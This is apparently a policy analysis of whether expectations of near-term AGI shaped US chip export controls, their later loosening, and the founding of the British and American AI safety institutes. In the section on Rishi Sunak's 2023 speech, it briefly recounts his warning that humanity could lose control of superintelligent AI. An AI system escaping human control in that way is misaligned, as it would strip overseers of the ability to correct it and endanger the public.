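Buchanan has given the most detailed account of the controls' origins of anyone who worked on them. He told ChinaTalk that he, Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins were part of a small group that arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power was central to AI. They thought AI would affect cyber operations, shape competition with China and keep improving as computing power grew, but they could not yet prove any of this to their colleagues. Jake Sullivan, the national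 security adviser, gave them a good deal of freedom while most of the White House was occupied with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

Getting the controls through the other departments took until October 2022. In one meeting, someone addressed Buchanan as "Professor Buchanan" and told him that he had worked out the theory, but that government was about practice. Buchanan wanted to be as aggressive as possible, while Sullivan had to balance other concerns. In a September 2022 speech, Sullivan called for as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, but the controls that followed were less aggressive than Buchanan would have chosen.

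When Schneider raised AGI, Buchanan answered that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies" and were long overdue regardless. He said that when he and his colleagues justified the controls, they talked about nuclear weapons, "cryptologic modeling" and other uses of the chips before they even considered very powerful AI.

He went further about the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States, and called it "not an AGI-focused policy at all". He said its purpose was to secure the supply of a component that the whole economy needs and to bring back lost manufacturing. Chhabra and Khan worked on both that law and the export controls. Since people who took advanced AI seriously also pursued policies unrelated to AGI, their involvement in a policy is poor evidence that AGI was the reason for it.

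In his answer about the controls, Buchanan mostly defends their merits, but a policy that makes sense without AGI may still have been adopted because an official expected AGI. He was speaking three years later about a policy he had helped to create and was proud of, and he has an obvious interest in showing that it does not depend on a contested forecast. He disclosed in the interview that he advises Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, has called for tighter controls. In March 2025 he had told Klein that the controls were part of a foundation for AGI. The two interviews are compatible, because an official who expects AGI may still choose a policy that he can defend to colleagues who do not.

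Chris Miller, who wrote the book *Chip War*, gives less weight to the nuclear and surveillance reasons. Brookings quotes him as saying that "the real cause" of the first controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that AI would advance with the help of better chips. In his account, concern about scaling laws led the administration to tighten the controls on AI chips. This contradicts the emphasis of the published rule but closely matches Buchanan's account. Both men attribute to officials a belief about what makes AI better, which is compatible with almost any date for AGI. Neither says that officials in 2022 expected AGI within ten years.

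Most of the evidence that officials held beliefs about AGI itself dates from after November 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT appeared. Three ideas spread through Washington's policy circles: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Transformer gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that has funded much of the work on advanced AI in Washington. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist.

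Transformer also cites a January 2025 Axios report on background conversations with Biden's most senior officials. Axios wrote that all of these conversations came back to China, and concluded that every move was meant to keep China from beating the United States "to the AI punch". The officials were still in office when they spoke, which gives the report some advantage over later interviews. However, an official could want to beat China at AI out of ordinary rivalry, without ever having thought about AGI.

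### How the idea reached the White House

Much of the thinking behind the controls came from a few connected organisations. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that the United States was not ready to compete with China. It recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. According to a WIRED report cited by Transformer, the work on the controls traces back to people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and at the White House science office, including Buchanan, Chhabra and Jason Matheny. Matheny had also worked at the NSCAI and had earlier studied risks to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the dangers of superintelligence were a main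 subject.

Open Philanthropy funded both CSET and RAND. It also paid for the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies during Biden's term. It had earlier given OpenAI $30 million, and it has close links to Anthropic. So people worried about AGI had ways to reach officials well before October 2022, but it is less certain which ideas officials took from them. Buchanan's 2020 article in Foreign Affairs urged the United States to shift its focus from data to computing power, and the NSCAI wanted more money for the military. Someone could support either proposal without believing that AGI was near.

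Some of the best-known statements of the AGI argument came too late to influence the first two rounds of controls. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Amodei proposed that allied democracies build powerful AI quickly while keeping chips from their rivals, an idea he credited to a RAND draft. In "Situational Awareness," published the same year, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the survival of the free world was at stake. Officials working on the diffusion rule could have read both essays.

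Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors argue, in a forthcoming paper that the Transformer article draws on, that the AI race with China is largely a story American companies told for their own benefit. They trace it to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

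The paper also argues that the story misrepresents China. China's AI Plus strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in 2026 says only that China will explore paths towards general AI, and Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power for a single effort. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because belief in it could provoke a real one.

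The critique is more persuasive about China's plans than about the causes of the controls. If American officials acted on a mistaken belief that China was racing to AGI, that belief was still a cause. China's present strategy is also partly a result of the controls. Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told Transformer that staking everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. Company lobbying also explains the controls poorly, because Nvidia had the most to lose and opposed them. Companies have cited the race with China to argue for looser regulation, bigger military contracts and stricter export controls, so belief in the race does not by itself determine which policy an official chooses.

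### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 controls can be explained without a belief in near-term AGI. American officials had already restricted exports to four Chinese supercomputing organisations in 2015, because of suspected nuclear weapons work, and to more in 2019 and 2021. The 2022 rule covered the production of advanced memory chips as well as the processors that train AI, which is consistent with a general concern about Chinese military technology. BIS also had a reason unrelated to AGI for restricting the whole country instead of named buyers. China deliberately mixes civilian and military research, so an American exporter often cannot tell who will end up using a chip.

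The Bureau of Industry and Security put the equipment restrictions into force on the day it filed the rule, and the chip restrictions two weeks later. When companies complained, it replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and supercomputer parts. A government that restricts any valuable product faces this problem, so the haste can also be explained without a belief in near-term AGI.

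Rivalry explains less well why the United States singled out AI chips before most politicians had given AI much thought. The conviction of Buchanan's group about computing power probably made a difference to that choice. Without it, controls on chipmaking equipment would still have been likely, given the NSCAI's recommendation, but limits on data-centre chips might have come a year or more later. This is good evidence that a belief about computing power affected the timing and focus of the controls. Some members of the group may also have privately expected AGI soon, and may have found the two beliefs hard to separate. But no document or testimony from before the decision shows that such an expectation changed what BIS did.

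Brookings claims that thinking about superintelligence led to both the 2023 update and the diffusion rule. By 2023 BIS was writing about "frontier" models and had designed the thresholds around chips for training them, but it was worried that such models would help with hypersonic missiles, cyber-attacks and battlefield decisions. Buchanan also testified that with hindsight he would have used performance density in 2022. If so, adding it in 2023, which was the main technical change, corrected an error in the original design and did not require any new belief about AGI.

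### The diffusion rule of January 2025

Part of the diffusion rule can more plausibly be attributed to an expectation of AGI. By then the idea was common in Washington, and Buchanan's interview with Klein, less than two months after Biden left office, shows that at least one senior adviser expected something close to AGI within a few years. The rule also had far greater drawbacks than earlier controls, which had drawn what CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls a "simple line" around China and a handful of other countries. Because the rule restricted sales to friendly states as well, officials had to risk offending them and accept larger losses for American companies.

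Officials did not give AGI as the reason for the AI diffusion rule when they announced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) begins with the danger that better models will help people make chemical or biological weapons, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance. It says only that improvements in AI "may continue" as developers increase scale and efficiency. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, was more confident in the press release, saying that AI would only grow more powerful. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries.

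Concern about smuggling explains part of the rule, since a third country through which Chinese companies can obtain chips needs a licence requirement too. It does not explain why an American company had to keep at least half of its chips in the United States, or why it could not put more than 7 per cent of them in any one friendly country outside the group of closest US allies. Those limits controlled where even trusted companies could build the largest AI systems. One possible motive is industrial policy, since a government may want data centres on its own soil. Another is the expectation that the computing power of the next few years will give a decisive advantage to whoever hosts it.

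The limits also make more sense if AGI is near. Chips sold in 2025 will be obsolete long before the 2060s, so their location would matter much less if AGI arrived then. Supporters outside government made similar arguments about timing. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) described a market that would produce the world's most powerful technological systems "in the coming years". CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) defended the rule's aims partly on the grounds that the same years would be critical in deciding which country led. Both arguments can be made without mentioning AGI, and an official who thought near-term AGI merely possible could have supported the limits as a hedge.

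A belief in near-term AGI more likely than not made the diffusion rule broader and stricter than it would otherwise have been, though smuggling would probably have led to some new licensing outside China anyway. The rule's date is weak evidence of such a belief, because officials who were about to lose office had reason to finish their work whatever they expected from AI. The largest gap in the evidence concerns Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department issued the rule. When she announced it, she spoke of the evolution of AI technology, the capabilities of adversaries and the wishes of allies, but did not indicate when, or whether, she expected AGI.

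## Loosening chip controls when superintelligence looked less close

The change of administration in January 2025 is a rough test of how much the chip controls depended on belief in near-term AGI. If they depended on it heavily, officials who did not share that belief should have loosened them. Some of Trump's advisers publicly denied that AGI was near. Within a year his administration had dropped the diffusion rule and agreed to let China buy a powerful chip that Biden's rules had blocked. But it also tightened some controls and never allowed Nvidia to sell China its best chips.

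### From the H20 to the H200

The administration's first big decision on chips for China was to restrict them. Nvidia had designed the H20, a chip well suited to running trained models, to stay within Biden's limits. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to a regulatory filing by Nvidia (2025), officials said they were worried the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

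A month later, the Commerce Department announced that it would repeal the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The announcement did not mention AGI. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told his staff not to enforce the rule, but BIS gave no date for the formal repeal or for a replacement, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*. The decision mattered most to countries other than China, which remained under strict controls that predated the rule. On the same day, BIS warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

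In July 2025 the administration lifted its own ban on the H20. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) says it did so because Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, personally lobbied Trump. Huang also agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the administration wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials were so angry that they told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether.

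On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS implemented this with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such sales, but would now judge them case by case. The new policy covers chips with memory bandwidth below a set limit and total processing performance below 21,000, more than four times the level at which the 2023 controls began to presume refusal.

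The rule caps a company's shipments of a chip such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau at half the number it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The company must certify that the exports will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for American customers. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment.

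The 25 per cent payment is technically an import duty. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS applied the new policy only to exports from the United States and still presumes that it will refuse shipments from elsewhere. Chips bound for China therefore have to enter the United States first. Trump imposed the duty on these imports in a proclamation of 14 January, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Brookings reports that some commentators consider the duty an illegal way of charging for export licences.

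Sales were slow to follow. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had reportedly cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the H200, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* describes them pulling back after guidance from Beijing. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia's sales to China of its licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, were $2.4 billion, about 2 per cent of its revenue. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, according to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

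On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Huang had resigned the week before, and a day earlier BIS had issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres in other countries, as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports. The United States still permitted H200 sales to vetted Chinese buyers when Nvidia stopped shipping.

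### What Trump's advisers said about AGI

On 9 August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the post in full. According to Sacks, doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming more specialised. He called AGI overhyped, but added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

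Sacks argues mostly against a sudden take-off rather than about when AGI will arrive. Five companies could all reach AGI in 2029, for example, without any of them leaving the others behind. His argument still weakens the AGI case for export controls, because a two-year delay harms China much less if it can catch up afterwards.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, addressed the date more directly in another X post, which *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* quotes. After GPT-5 had disappointed many people, he called "this notion of imminent AGI" a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". A single disappointing model could reasonably make someone doubt that AGI was a year away, but it could not prove that AGI would not arrive within ten years.

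GPT-5 was a poor test even of the shorter forecast. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the company could have built another giant model but, being short of processors, chose to make one that was cheaper to run. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes him in *GPT-5* (2025) and argues that Washington was mistaking a botched product launch for a lack of progress. The advisers were not alone, however. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) describes a general retreat from talk of AGI that summer. Eric Schmidt, who had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, was now telling Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

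Both posts came after the administration had dropped the diffusion rule and lifted the H20 ban, so disappointment over GPT-5 cannot have caused either decision. Mowshowitz makes this point in response to a Financial Times article in which analysts said Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to making American chips and models dominate the world. He thinks the administration had made market share its goal months earlier. But he also says Sacks had been making the same argument since joining the administration. If so, an older scepticism about AGI could still have influenced the decisions.

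### From denial to diffusion

"Diffusion" was the name of a Biden-era rule that limited where American chips could go, but under Trump it came to mean spreading American technology as widely as possible. Transformer reports that Sacks defined winning the race to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The AI Action Plan of July 2025 offered American AI exports to every country willing to join an American alliance.

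Sacks applied similar reasoning to China, arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for Chinese companies to have a reason to build their own. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the H200 decision followed months of internal debate about Huawei's progress. Officials seem to have concluded that they could slow China's push for chip independence by selling it the H200 while withholding newer chips.

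The benefits of this strategy would take years to appear. A Chinese developer who gets used to Nvidia's software might keep buying its chips for a decade, but China can use the computing power as soon as the chips are running. An official who expected AGI in three years would normally worry more about the computing power than the developer's habits. The sales to China are therefore better evidence of doubt about near-term AGI than the sales to friendly countries. Still, an official might expect AGI soon and allow the sales anyway, thinking that Huawei would supply whatever Nvidia did not.

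### Eight worlds and their export controls

Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the H200 decision "nuts". The following month, he and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, published a framework for such decisions in Foreign Affairs. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they ask whether AI will progress towards superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy for rivals to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

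| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What it implies for export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten them as far as the government can enforce, at every stage of chip production |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | No specific advice on chip exports; protect computing power, model weights and talent |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Nearly useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise they can buy some time |
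| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | No specific advice; use a brief lead to strengthen defences or to block others |
| 5 | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Still valuable for slowing China, but should not hinder American sales elsewhere |
| 6 | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | No specific advice; welcome partners but keep critical parts at home |
| 7 | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Less useful, and possibly harmful to the spread of American systems |
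| 8 | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | No specific advice; concentrate on spreading American and allied systems |

Export controls are worth having in world 5, where nobody builds superintelligence, and may be nearly useless in world 3, where somebody does. How easily China can catch up matters at least as much as whether superintelligence is coming. Suppose selling H200s to China would bring the United States a benefit of 1. If China could not catch up without the chips, the sale might also do harm of 20 if superintelligence arrived while they were still useful, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance of that was below 5 per cent. If China could easily catch up without them, the harm might be only 2, and the sale would be worthwhile at any chance below 50 per cent. Two officials who both put the chance at 20 per cent could therefore disagree about the sale only because they disagreed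 about how easily China could catch up.

Sullivan and Feldman add that policy partly determines which world comes about, since looser export controls make catching up easier. They don't say which world they consider most likely. They want officials to choose one as a base case, protect against the worst of the others, and prefer reversible policies. By that standard chip sales are risky, because Washington can stop issuing licences but cannot take back chips already installed in a Chinese data centre. Under this framework, Sullivan could also support strict controls as a hedge without expecting superintelligence soon.

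### If superintelligence is not imminent

Brookings used the framework in February 2026 to defend the H200 decision. It argues that delaying China by a few years gains much less if superintelligence is not in prospect, while American companies still lose the top end of the world's biggest chip market to Chinese chipmakers. It adds that the leading models have become so alike that some analysts regard them as commodities, which sell on price and ease of use.

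This is a reasonable argument against the strictest possible controls, but a weaker one against controls in general, because the military case for them does not depend on superintelligence. The administration evidently agreed, because it kept the more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips from China on security grounds.

Brookings's claim that scaling had stalled has not held up well. It was based on modest benchmark gains and a lack of dramatic breakthroughs, but models like Mythos soon followed. Better training methods may account for part of this progress, so more computation alone might not have produced it. The progress removes one of the main reasons Brookings gave for thinking that superintelligence was not close, though it does not show that superintelligence is close.

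Brookings also took the success of Chinese models as a sign that controls had limited effect. The Indian Express describes a later study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, which suggest that developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If the study is right, some of China's success came from evading the controls, which is a reason to enforce them better. The November 2026 rule on remote access tightened the controls. But Nvidia was by then under pressure from both parties in Congress over China's access to its chips, so the rule is poor evidence that officials had come to expect superintelligence.

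### Other explanations for the reversal

The change of party explains the end of the diffusion rule fairly well. When Kessler announced the repeal, he rejected Biden's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies" in general. The new administration had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and it soon renamed the AI Safety Institute. A Republican government might well have dropped a rule that American chip companies hated even if all its officials had expected AGI by 2028.

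Huang's lobbying fits the timing of the H20 decisions much better than party or a change in beliefs about AGI. Party cannot explain them because Trump's administration restricted the chip in April and released it in July, and former officials from his first term were among those who wrote to Lutnick to protest. A change in beliefs about AGI is also unlikely to explain them, since the same president and advisers were in office throughout and GPT-5 had not yet appeared. An official who thinks AGI is distant can more easily accept Huang's argument that America gains if China depends on American chips, so scepticism may have helped him without causing the change in policy.

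Nvidia's lobbying did not always succeed. The company also wanted to sell Blackwell chips to China, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the administration never agreed.

Trade talks may explain part of the H200 decision. In October 2025, China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Trump then met Xi Jinping and approved the H200 sales soon afterwards. But if the approval was a concession, China made surprisingly little use of it. Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200, according to a note in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. China may still have valued the gesture, or wanted the right to buy the chips later, while it protected its own chipmakers.

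Sceptics of near-term AGI loosened the controls, but there were many other reasons to loosen them, so this is only weak evidence that belief in AGI had supported the controls. Suppose the chance of some loosening under Trump was 90 per cent if that belief had been important to Biden's controls, and 60 per cent if it had not. Someone who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the belief had been important would raise it only to 60 per cent after the loosening. If the administration had tightened every control while its advisers called AGI overhyped, the belief would have looked much less important.

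The controls that Trump kept are more informative. His administration still refused to sell China the best American chips even though its advisers dismissed imminent AGI, so belief in near-term AGI is not necessary for strict controls on them. That belief may still have made Biden's controls earlier or broader. It is also uncertain how sceptical Trump's administration was, because Transformer describes its officials as divided about imminent AGI. Trump himself approved the H200 sales, and the posts by Sacks and Krishnan do not establish what he expected.

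## The British and American AI safety institutes

Chip controls cost Nvidia billions of dollars. An institute that tests AI models costs far less and takes business from almost no company, so a government can found one with little confidence that AGI is near. Britain and the United States both did so in November 2023. The British decision is easier to study because Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said publicly how likely he thought the worst outcomes were and why he was acting anyway.

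### From a taskforce to an institute

The British institute began as a programme to help the country use AI. In March 2023 the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and in April it gave the taskforce £100 million. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, ministers said they wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities in this technology. They cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity. They expected the taskforce to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first trials within six months.

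Ministers also wanted the models to be safe, mostly so that businesses and the public would trust them enough to use them. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, emphasised safety most. She called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop and promised that the taskforce would prioritise them. Neither she nor Sunak mentioned AGI.

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed dangers ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and the three companies agreed to work with the taskforce.

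By mid-June the taskforce's emphasis had shifted toward safety research. Ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes safety research as a key focus for the months before an international summit in Britain. AI companies had by then promised early or priority access to their models. Hogarth said AI safety had been short of resources while the technology's capabilities accelerated. In April he had published a Financial Times essay, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", in which "God-like AI" meant AGI. The government introduced him as an entrepreneur and the co-author of an annual report on AI, and did not mention the essay.

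In September the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government still put economic growth ahead of safety risks when it explained to the UK Parliament why frontier models mattered. On 26 October Sunak announced that Britain would set up the world's first AI Safety Institute and published the government's analysis of AI's risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies.

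The summit opened the following week at Bletchley Park. Countries including the United States and China signed a declaration there warning that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called AI the greatest breakthrough of our time and promised to keep people safe while they benefited from it. The taskforce became the institute, and Hogarth remained its chair.

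### How likely Sunak thought the danger was

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) announced the institute and gave his fullest account of his reasons for creating it. He began with dangers that don't depend on AGI, such as the use of AI for chemical or biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks and fraud. He then said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could completely lose control of AI, through the kind of AI "sometimes referred to as 'super intelligence'". He told people not to lose sleep over this "right now" and added that some experts thought it would never happen. He thought leaders should act anyway, because the consequences would be so serious and AI developers themselves were warning about them.

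That reasoning treats the taskforce as a hedge, and the taskforce was cheap enough to be justified as one. Suppose that losing control of AI would cost Britain £1 trillion, less than half of its annual economic output. Spending £100 million would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that loss by one in ten thousand. To justify the spending, an official who put the chance at only 1 per cent would have to believe that the taskforce could remove a hundredth of that risk. Sunak's decision to spend the money is therefore very weak evidence of what he expected.

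Sunak called losing control of superintelligence unlikely, but he did not say how likely he thought superintelligence itself was or when it might arrive. His words are consistent with very different views on that question. For example, one official might think there is a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years and a 10 per cent chance that people lose control of it if it does. Another might put those chances at 10 per cent and 50 per cent. Both would put the chance of losing control within ten years at 5 per cent.

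Sunak may also have been more worried than he sounded. He said he did not want to be alarmist, and announcing that he expected superintelligence by 2030 would have caused a panic. He clearly expected rapid progress, since he said each new wave of models would have better chips and more computing power. But he spent more of the speech on growth, jobs and medicine than on the risk of losing control of AI. He also promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computers. Belief in near-term AGI might well explain the supercomputer, but the spending on quantum computers looks more like a general enthusiasm for technology.

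On this evidence, Sunak was probably hedging. If he privately expected AGI soon, he did not say so, and he could have founded the institute without expecting it.

Hogarth is more likely to have held the belief, given his essay. But ministers had created the taskforce and secured its £100 million before he arrived, so his views can explain only what it did under him. His appointment is still some evidence about the ministers who chose him. They picked an investor who had just called for companies to slow down, when they could have had one with no public position on AGI. They may have agreed with him, or they may equally have wanted someone AI researchers would be willing to work for, and few people with experience of running companies had followed the subject as closely.

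### Whether Britain would have done it anyway

ChatGPT is enough to explain why Britain had a taskforce. Ministers mentioned ChatGPT when they announced the funding, and their reasons at that point were economic. The taskforce's turn towards safety research, between late April and mid-June 2023, is harder to explain. Chatbots did not become noticeably more dangerous in those eight weeks. The risk that criminals or terrorists would misuse AI was no greater in June than in April, so it can't easily account for the change unless ministers had only just learned of it.

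Two other things did change. First, ministers heard warnings about future AI from the company heads whom Sunak met in May and from hundreds of experts who signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak later quoted that statement in his speech. Second, in the same weeks, the government agreed to host an international summit. The effect of the warnings is difficult to separate from that of diplomatic ambition, because the summit was about the risks described in the warnings.

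Sunak had diplomatic ambitions. He wanted the first international statement on AI's risks and a global panel of experts modelled on the one that assesses climate science, and he was proud of having invited China. He could have pursued those ambitions with a summit on AI and employment, or on AI in medicine, so the choice of frontier safety suggests that the warnings had some influence. However, Britain also had practical reasons to choose that subject. Hardly any other government was working on it, and the leading companies had already given Britain privileged access to their models. Sunak said this access was why the country was so well placed to create the institute.

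Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaint that the government was concentrating on speculative catastrophes and neglecting the harm AI was already doing. If ministers had only been responding to public unease about ChatGPT, they would probably have started with harms people already faced, such as fraud and biased decisions. Sunak included bias and misinformation in the institute's remit, but he built the institute around testing new models. A body mainly concerned with bias would have spent more of its time on the systems that employers and public agencies were already using.

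Concern about misuse could have led to the same focus without any thought of AGI. The newest and most capable models are the most able to help someone design a pathogen, so a government worried about biological weapons would also want to test them before release. This is the strongest rival explanation for the institute's work, but it explains less well why ministers went from talking about productivity in April to talking about existential threats in May.

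The speed of the British effort does not show that ministers thought time was short. The government announced an institute six months after funding a taskforce. It copied the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Covid vaccines in 2020, and had the new body report directly to the prime minister so that it could make decisions quickly. But ministers chose that design in April, when they were mainly talking about adoption and competitiveness, so it is not evidence that they feared AGI. The timing of the October announcement is easily explained by the AI safety summit Sunak was about to host, where he needed something to show the other governments.

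Sunak gave another reason for the institute that would apply however far off AGI was. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the companies making it, compared this to letting them mark their own homework, and argued that only governments could properly assess dangers to national security. He had also decided against rushing into regulation, partly because he thought nobody could yet write sensible laws for a technology they did not understand. By setting up an institute, he could respond to the alarm without imposing anything on the industry, which also suited the companies.

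Without the warnings about extreme risks, Britain would probably still have set up a government team to test AI models within a year or two. The obvious place for it was an existing security agency, where it would have worked mostly on cyber-attacks. A separate institute by the end of 2023, with leading researchers on its staff and a remit that included loss of control over AI, would have been much less likely. Concern about very advanced AI therefore probably affected the institute's timing and focus. As far as anyone can tell, though, the people who thought such AI was close were Hogarth and the company heads, who persuaded a prime minister that the possibility justified spending £100 million.

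### The American institute

The United States announced its own institute during the Bletchley summit, within a week of Sunak's speech and two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. It became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidelines. NIST is not a regulator and cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The institute therefore depended on voluntary agreements, under which the leading companies shared details of their models and followed the administration's guidelines on testing. In October 2024, Biden's national security memorandum gave the institute further duties.

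The evidence that officials believed in near-term AGI is better for the American institute than for the British one. Buchanan, who expected something close to AGI within a few years, counted the institute as part of the groundwork for it. But he said so sixteen months after the announcement, and Gina Raimondo, whose department housed the institute, has given no comparable account of what she expected.

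Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, came from the White House's economic policy staff. She concentrated on the most advanced models, which would fit a belief that AGI was near. But she usually justified the work by arguing that safer AI would earn people's trust and so speed up adoption. Donelan had said much the same about the British taskforce, and the argument does not depend on AGI ever being built.

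The American institute's budget also counts against seeing it as a serious preparation for AGI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports a budget of $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the two years before. Mint's opinion article *AI oversight* gives the British institute's budget as about £66 million a year, following a grant of £240 million in 2025. Britain has thus spent roughly eight times as much as the United States, even though its prime minister called the danger unlikely and an American presidential adviser expected something like AGI by the end of the decade.

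The difference in funding between the two institutes is partly constitutional. A British prime minister with a majority in Parliament can fund a new body in weeks, whereas an American president has to get the money from Congress. Britain also had more to gain. It has few frontier companies of its own, so a well-funded institute was one of the few ways it could have much influence over such companies. For both reasons, spending is a poor measure of what officials in either country believed.

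NIST was already writing voluntary guidelines on AI risks before anyone proposed an institute, and it would probably have begun testing large language models after ChatGPT whatever Biden's advisers expected about AGI. The British plan gave the Americans a reason to act immediately, since the US government was unlikely to let another government lead the testing of American companies' models. The expectation of AGI may well have added to the American institute's focus on frontier models, but the evidence is thinner than in the British case, where successive announcements show the change in emphasis.

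### New names and new work

Both governments dropped the word "safety" in 2025. In February, the Labour government, which had replaced Sunak's, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. The Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, according to the EA Crux Project wiki. After Trump's order on terminology in September 2026, CAISI became NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its job is to be industry's main point of contact for testing commercial systems.

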